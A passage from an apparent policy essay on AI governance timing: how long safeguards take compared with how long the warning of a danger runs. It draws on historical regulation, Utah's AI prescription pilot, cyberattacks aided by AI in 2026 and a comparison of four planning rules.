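| Anthropic's ASL-3 protection for model weights | Standard set, September 2023 | May 2025 | 20 months |
| California's safety law for leading AI developers | First bill, February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 months |
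| European Union's AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | August 2024 | 39 months |
| US standards for quantum-resistant encryption | Call for proposals, December 2016 | August 2024 | 92 months |

Anthropic's safeguard was the quickest, but it was never meant to stop the best state hackers. In a 2024 study for the research organization RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues concluded that protecting model weights from those hackers would take years of further investment. California's governor vetoed the first bill, and legislators passed a narrower one the following year. European legislators were still debating their law when ChatGPT appeared, so they had to add rules for general-purpose models. The law entered into force in August 2024, but most of its duties were to begin later.

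Late standards can delay a law that depends on them. In May 2023 the European Commission asked standards bodies to write the technical details for the AI Act by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Tests also take time to prepare. AISI needed five months to design, build and secure its Zero Energy range, and the models beat it the first time AISI used it. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer" (quoted in Constantin).

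Some of these lead times would shrink in an emergency. Companies developed Covid-19 vaccines in under a year, while most earlier vaccines had taken at least several years. But scientists had already spent years studying related coronaviruses and the messenger-RNA method that two of the first vaccines used. Regulators can also start with a simpler safeguard. Kenya's central bank supervised M-Pesa by letter for years before it had detailed regulations.

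### The cost of starting too early

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma now named after him. People can change a technology easily while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Nuclear regulators faced this later difficulty once utilities had dozens of large reactors under construction.

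Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 illustrates the first half. Parliament was worried that heavy steam engines hauling loads on public roads were damaging the surface and frightening horses, so it limited them to four miles per hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament relaxed the flag rule in 1878, but the speed limits still applied when the first petrol cars reached Britain in the 1890s. In 1896 it exempted light vehicles and raised their limit to 14 miles per hour.

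The act was a reasonable response to the vehicles of 1865, but it later subjected light cars to rules designed for traction engines. Historians disagree about how far it held back British carmakers, who also faced strong French and German competitors. An AI law written around today's chatbots or robots could be just as poorly suited to later systems. In the decision rule, this risk raises *C*, because a poorly targeted safeguard costs money to build, hinders useful products and then needs replacing.

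Collingridge recommended choices that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong. A state regulator can do this by starting with strict oversight and relaxing it as results come in. In October 2026, Utah began letting an AI system from the company Nolla Health issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of skin treatments. A physician has to approve every prescription for the first 100 patients. From then until the 500th patient, physicians review the AI's decisions after it makes them, and after that they check a weekly sample.

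The pilot doesn't depend on a warning interval, because its strictest safeguard applied from the first day. It also produces the information that Collingridge thought regulators lacked. If physicians find no serious errors among 100 patients, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3%. After 500 patients without a serious error, the limit falls to about 0.6%. That may be good enough for acne creams, as long as Utah extends the strict phases if physicians find errors, but not for a drug that could kill one patient in a thousand. And no regulator could collect evidence on catastrophes by waiting for a few hundred trials.

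### Whether slow adoption leaves time

Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people to have much more time than the hacking tests suggest. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that AI will affect society as earlier technologies did, through gradual adoption by people and institutions. They forecast that the effects of advanced AI will unfold slowly, even if they are transformative, according to UMass Amherst's *AI as Normal Technology with Arvind Narayanan*.

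*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of an AI method from the products built on it and from people's use of those products. Narayanan's slides of the same title add a last step, in which people and organizations adapt. The paper's main historical example is electricity. According to a summary of the paper, factories took about forty years to become much more productive with electricity because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

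If they are right, the warning interval should run until people use a dangerous ability widely, not until a model first has it. If the sign appears five months before the ability, detecting it takes three months and the safeguard takes another 18, the safeguard will be ready 16 months after the ability appears. Planners would therefore need wide adoption to take at least that long.

Events in the summer of 2026 seemed to support Narayanan and Kapoor. In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. But on September 22, Martin reported that software makers were fixing flaws at record rates and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks (*AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). According to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming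 months, warns cyber chief* (2026), officials still hadn't seen such a rise in early November, although developers of the Linux operating system had fixed more than a thousand flaws in a month.

Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, as Martin reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (2026). The rise therefore began about five months after Mythos Preview, and the NCSC announced it two to three months after that. The two November statements may not conflict, since AI could assist more attacks without greatly increasing the total number of attacks.

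The attackers relied on familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC said their tools gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that AI is continuous with earlier technology, and it means ordinary precautions still help. But adoption was fast. A criminal group can try a new tool without a procurement process, staff training or a regulator's approval, and it doesn't need the strongest model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that a long run on one of its ranges cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, compared with $46 and $1.19 with the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, though the cheapest model made less progress.

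Defenders do have to change their organizations. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can, so attacks would probably grow faster than automated defenses. Slow adoption can therefore lengthen a safeguard's lead time without lengthening the warning interval. Slow adoption gives people more time to prepare for job losses than for hacking, because job losses depend on employers reorganizing work.

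A few months of attacks can't refute a forecast about decades of economic change. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't recommend waiting. They want governments to build resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from many kinds of harm, and they oppose drastic measures based on fears of superintelligence. In their later essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they urge institutions to "react nimbly" to effects nobody foresaw, instead of relying on prediction. That advice works for safeguards that take weeks, but when a standard takes seven years to write, an institution can react nimbly only if it has already done most of the work.

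### Four planning rules on one case

Suppose a government wants three safeguards: rules for agents, audits of automated AI research, and a safety standard for household robots. Officials expect agents to become dangerous first, then robots, then automated research, but automated research becomes dangerous before robots do. The first sign of each danger appears 8 months before the danger itself, and officials notice the sign 3 months after it appears.

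The government could use any of four planning rules:

- By era: start work on each safeguard when the previous stage arrives. Chatbots are already here, so work on agents starts at once.
- By threshold: start when officials notice the first sign of that particular danger.
- By lead time: start now on anything that would be late if officials waited for a sign.
- General resilience: spend the money on measures that help with many dangers, such as backups, faster software updates and emergency plans.

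| | Agents | Automated research | Robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard's lead time | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
| Danger arrives | Month 12 | Month 20 | Month 40 |
| By era | On time | 38 months late | 4 months early |
| By threshold | 7 months late | 13 months late | 19 months late |
| By lead time | On time | 2 months early | 16 months early |
| General resilience | Some protection | Little protection | Some protection |

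Planning by era works for agents and robots but fails badly for automated research, because officials don't start work on the audits until robots arrive in month 40. Getting the order right wouldn't have been enough. If robots had come in month 20 and automated research in month 40, the audits would have been ready in time, but the robot standard would have been 16 months late.

Planning by threshold doesn't depend on the order, but here every safeguard is late because the warnings are too short. With warnings of 27 months, all three would be on time. Planning by threshold also wastes the least money on false alarms. If household robots never became common, officials planning by era or by lead time would have paid for a robot standard, while those planning by threshold wouldn't have.

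Planning by lead time is the only rule that gets all three safeguards ready, but it requires the government to pay three teams at once. One of those teams writes a standard for robots that nobody has seen, which carries the same risk of misdirection as the Locomotive Act. Officials can reduce the cost by forecasting the earliest plausible arrival date. If household robots are very unlikely before month 36, work on a 24-month standard can wait until month 12.

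General resilience needs the least forecasting, and British and American experts were recommending it against hacking in 2026. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) called for urgent investment in resilience and warned of AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, from the American policy institute CSIS, urges every organization that uses business software to strengthen its defenses, ideally within a few months. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) repeated the warning on the day of AISI's December announcement. A hospital with good backups can recover from an attack by a person, an agent or a hijacked robot. But backups don't help a government find out whether a company's AI is training its own successor.

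Governments can combine the rules by doing the slow work early and putting a safeguard into effect only when a threshold is reached. For automated research, a legislature could pass the audit law now and pay for inspectors to train, but require audits only once AI does a certain share of a company's research. If two months of work remained after officials noticed the sign, the audits would start three months before the danger arrived. Companies would face no audits until then, though taxpayers would pay the inspectors in the meantime.
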